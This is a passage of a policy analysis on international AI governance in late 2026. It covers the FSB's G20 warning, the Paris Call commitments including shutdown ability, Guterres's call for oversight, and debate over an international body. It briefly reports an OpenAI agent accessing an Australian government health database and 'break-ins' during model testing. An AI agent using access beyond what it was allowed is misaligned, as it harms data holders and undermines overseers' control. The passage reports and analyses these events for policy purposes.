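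Its chair, Bank of England governor Andrew Bailey, wrote to G20 finance ministers before their meeting on 31 August. According to the FSB, he warned that frontier AI could change "the speed, scale and economics of cyber risk" and damage confidence across the system. He asked authorities to support safe release and deployment of models "on a global basis". Seers reported for Reuters that Bailey thought many countries had no system for managing the deployment of advanced models.

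The warning is awkward for the American position because it came from an expert sector body, the kind of institution that ministers praise in III.1. Bailey's request also goes beyond finance, because banking supervisors do not decide when developers release their models.

Finance ministers did not take up his point about model release. They recognised "potential financial sector and other sector-specific risks" from AI and said they looked forward to an FSB paper on sound practices for adopting it. China objected to four paragraphs of their statement, but not to the one on the FSB. The United States and China therefore both accepted international work on AI when an established financial body was doing it.

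### The Paris Call

On 9 November, President Emmanuel Macron hosted around 50 political leaders, executives and researchers, many of them by video, to agree the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. Governments and companies both signed the declaration, which covers frontier models. Supporters can keep joining, so lists of supporters differ. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) named six countries: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. A day later, the Dutch government's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) added Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone.

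OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral were among the companies that signed Macron's Paris Call. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*), although Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, took part in the discussions. Google and Meta had signed Trump's accord in September, so they were evidently willing to make voluntary promises about safety, at least in Washington.

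Signatories promised three main things:

- **Evaluation:** They will develop a common framework for testing frontier models and publish results that are not sensitive in a standard format.
- **Responsibility:** Developers will disclose known risks and be able to shut down models under their control, including during training and internal use.
- **Warnings:** Governments and companies will share information about serious incidents and offer whistleblowers confidential channels.

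The promise about internal use is relevant to the summer's break-ins, which happened during testing. But the Call sets no common limits on acceptable risk and creates no institution, and the French safety group CeSIA said it was too weak. Signatories point to the existing network of institutes and agree only to explore "whether a cooperation mechanism would help".

This caution makes the Paris Call compatible with the Carolina Principles, since cooperation is voluntary and supervision stays national. But the Call may still push governments towards stronger domestic authorities. Signatories committed to strict compliance, "across the model lifecycle", with safety standards that national authorities set or recognise, under those authorities' oversight. Sector regulators rarely have power over how a laboratory trains a model, so a government that took this commitment seriously would have to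 give that power to an existing regulator or a new one.

### Guterres's proposal

Two weeks later, the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, asked for something closer to what Washington fears. At the end of an AI safety summit in Barbados on 23 November, he urged countries to develop, within a year, a multilateral framework for managing AI risks with independent and credible oversight, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). The deadline added urgency to a call he had already made in September.

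The UN chief suggested that countries could start by agreeing on safety measures, a testing regime and basic oversight requirements (The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026)). The next day he told the Security Council that governments should use the panel and the Global Dialogue to build this cooperation, and should agree on common baselines for frontier systems (Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026)). He compared AI to aviation, medicine and nuclear energy, where he said public trust grew because governments held manufacturers to account.

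These accounts leave open who would do the overseeing. Guterres could have in mind a new agency, a stronger role for the panel, or outside auditors who follow common rules. Shared test methods would fit III.4 of the Carolina Principles fairly well, but an inspectorate with a right to enter laboratories would go far beyond voluntary cooperation.

The timetable is very ambitious. Guterres's term ends on 31 December 2026, so his successor will have to do most of the persuading. The General Assembly could create an oversight body even if the United States voted against it, but its resolutions would not oblige American companies to admit inspectors. The Security Council can impose legal duties on states, but the United States has a veto.

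The Barbados summit also showed that many developing countries want more than safety rules. Participants proposed regional pools of AI chips to give poorer countries at least a basic level of computing power. Kratsios makes a similar point about access, but he proposes American exports and financing instead of shared infrastructure.

### Does a cross-border risk need an international body?

The argument for an international body starts with harm that crosses borders. On 23 September, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had accessed a government database of health statistics, as the Center on International Cooperation notes. Australian regulators can examine how the government protected its data, but they cannot inspect a laboratory in California to find out why the agent accessed the database. Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who co-chairs the UN panel, told the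 Security Council the same day that AI beyond human control was a danger "none can contain alone" (The News International's *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders* (2026)).

Competition makes this worse. A government may hesitate to delay its own developers if it thinks a rival will not delay its own. Each might accept a limit that applied to both, but only if it could check that the other was keeping to it. *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council* (Borenstein and Peltz, 2026) reports that Dario Amodei of Anthropic asked the Council for common testing standards and ways to verify what models can do. An agreement between national regulators would help only if it included both the United States and China, and the network of institutes was founded without China.

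Countries with no large AI developers have the most to gain, but The Next Web observes that they are the least able to insist on international standards. Australia, a close American ally, can probably get answers from OpenAI, but Sierra Leone would have a harder time. A body required to share findings with all its members would help Sierra Leone more than a promise of cooperation among regulators who already know one another.

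Opponents answer that only national governments can enforce rules on companies, as Gill himself acknowledged. Regulators can share test results and warn one another about incidents without a global authority, and they can act sooner than one could. The Stimson Center, an American think tank, argues that many UN procedures date from "an era of telegrams" and cannot keep up with AI. A slow body might still be useful for collecting evidence, but it would be poorly suited to deciding within 30 days whether a model is safe to release.

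Kratsios also objects on political grounds, fearing that centralised control in the name of safety could become a tool of tyranny. This risk is remote for a panel of scientists, but more serious for an organisation that could decide who may train a powerful model, because authoritarian governments would have a say in its decisions.

Financial regulation gives some support to both sides. Regulators agree on rules such as Basel III, a set of safeguards for banks, through international committees, and each country applies them through its own supervisors, so nobody had to create a world banking regulator. But regulators settled the last part of Basel III in 2017, and in September 2026 finance ministers were still sharing updates on how to implement it. A nine-year process would be much too slow for AI models.

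Cooperation among national regulators could well be enough for testing methods and incident warnings once each regulator has the legal power to get information from developers, which many still lack. Rival powers would need some form of joint verification for limits that they must trust each other to keep. The UN could host it, or the United States and China could build on their deal about incidents, but both governments would have to consent in either case. Even inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency generally work under agreements that states have accepted.

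### Members that endorsed the Principles and back international bodies

Several governments that took part in the Chapel Hill consensus have called for more international governance of AI. At the Security Council three weeks later, France's foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, urged countries to write common rules within the UN and build a global governance mechanism, Xinhua reported. China has said since at least 2025 that it wants the UN to play a central role, and it is also promoting its own organisation.

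Canada and Japan have gone less far. They signed the Paris Call, which commits them to common evaluation methods but not to a new body. South Korea put AI on the Security Council's agenda during its presidency in September 2025, although chairing a debate is weak evidence of support for an institution. President Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva of Brazil has called at the UN for AI regulation, but national laws could satisfy that call.

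Russia is closer to the United States on this question than to China. Its deputy ambassador told the Council that states should decide on controls at the national level, and that any dialogue should be between governments and proceed by consensus. Russia and the United States could therefore read the preamble's sovereignty clause in much the same way.

Britain may test how much the clause allows. Its foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, told the Council that Britain would make control of AI central to its G20 presidency in 2027 and seek a single set of global standards for safe development. Britain can cite III.4 if it pursues technical standards through existing organisations, but it will need a new agreement if it wants governments to promise to enforce them. The United States will still take part in those negotiations.
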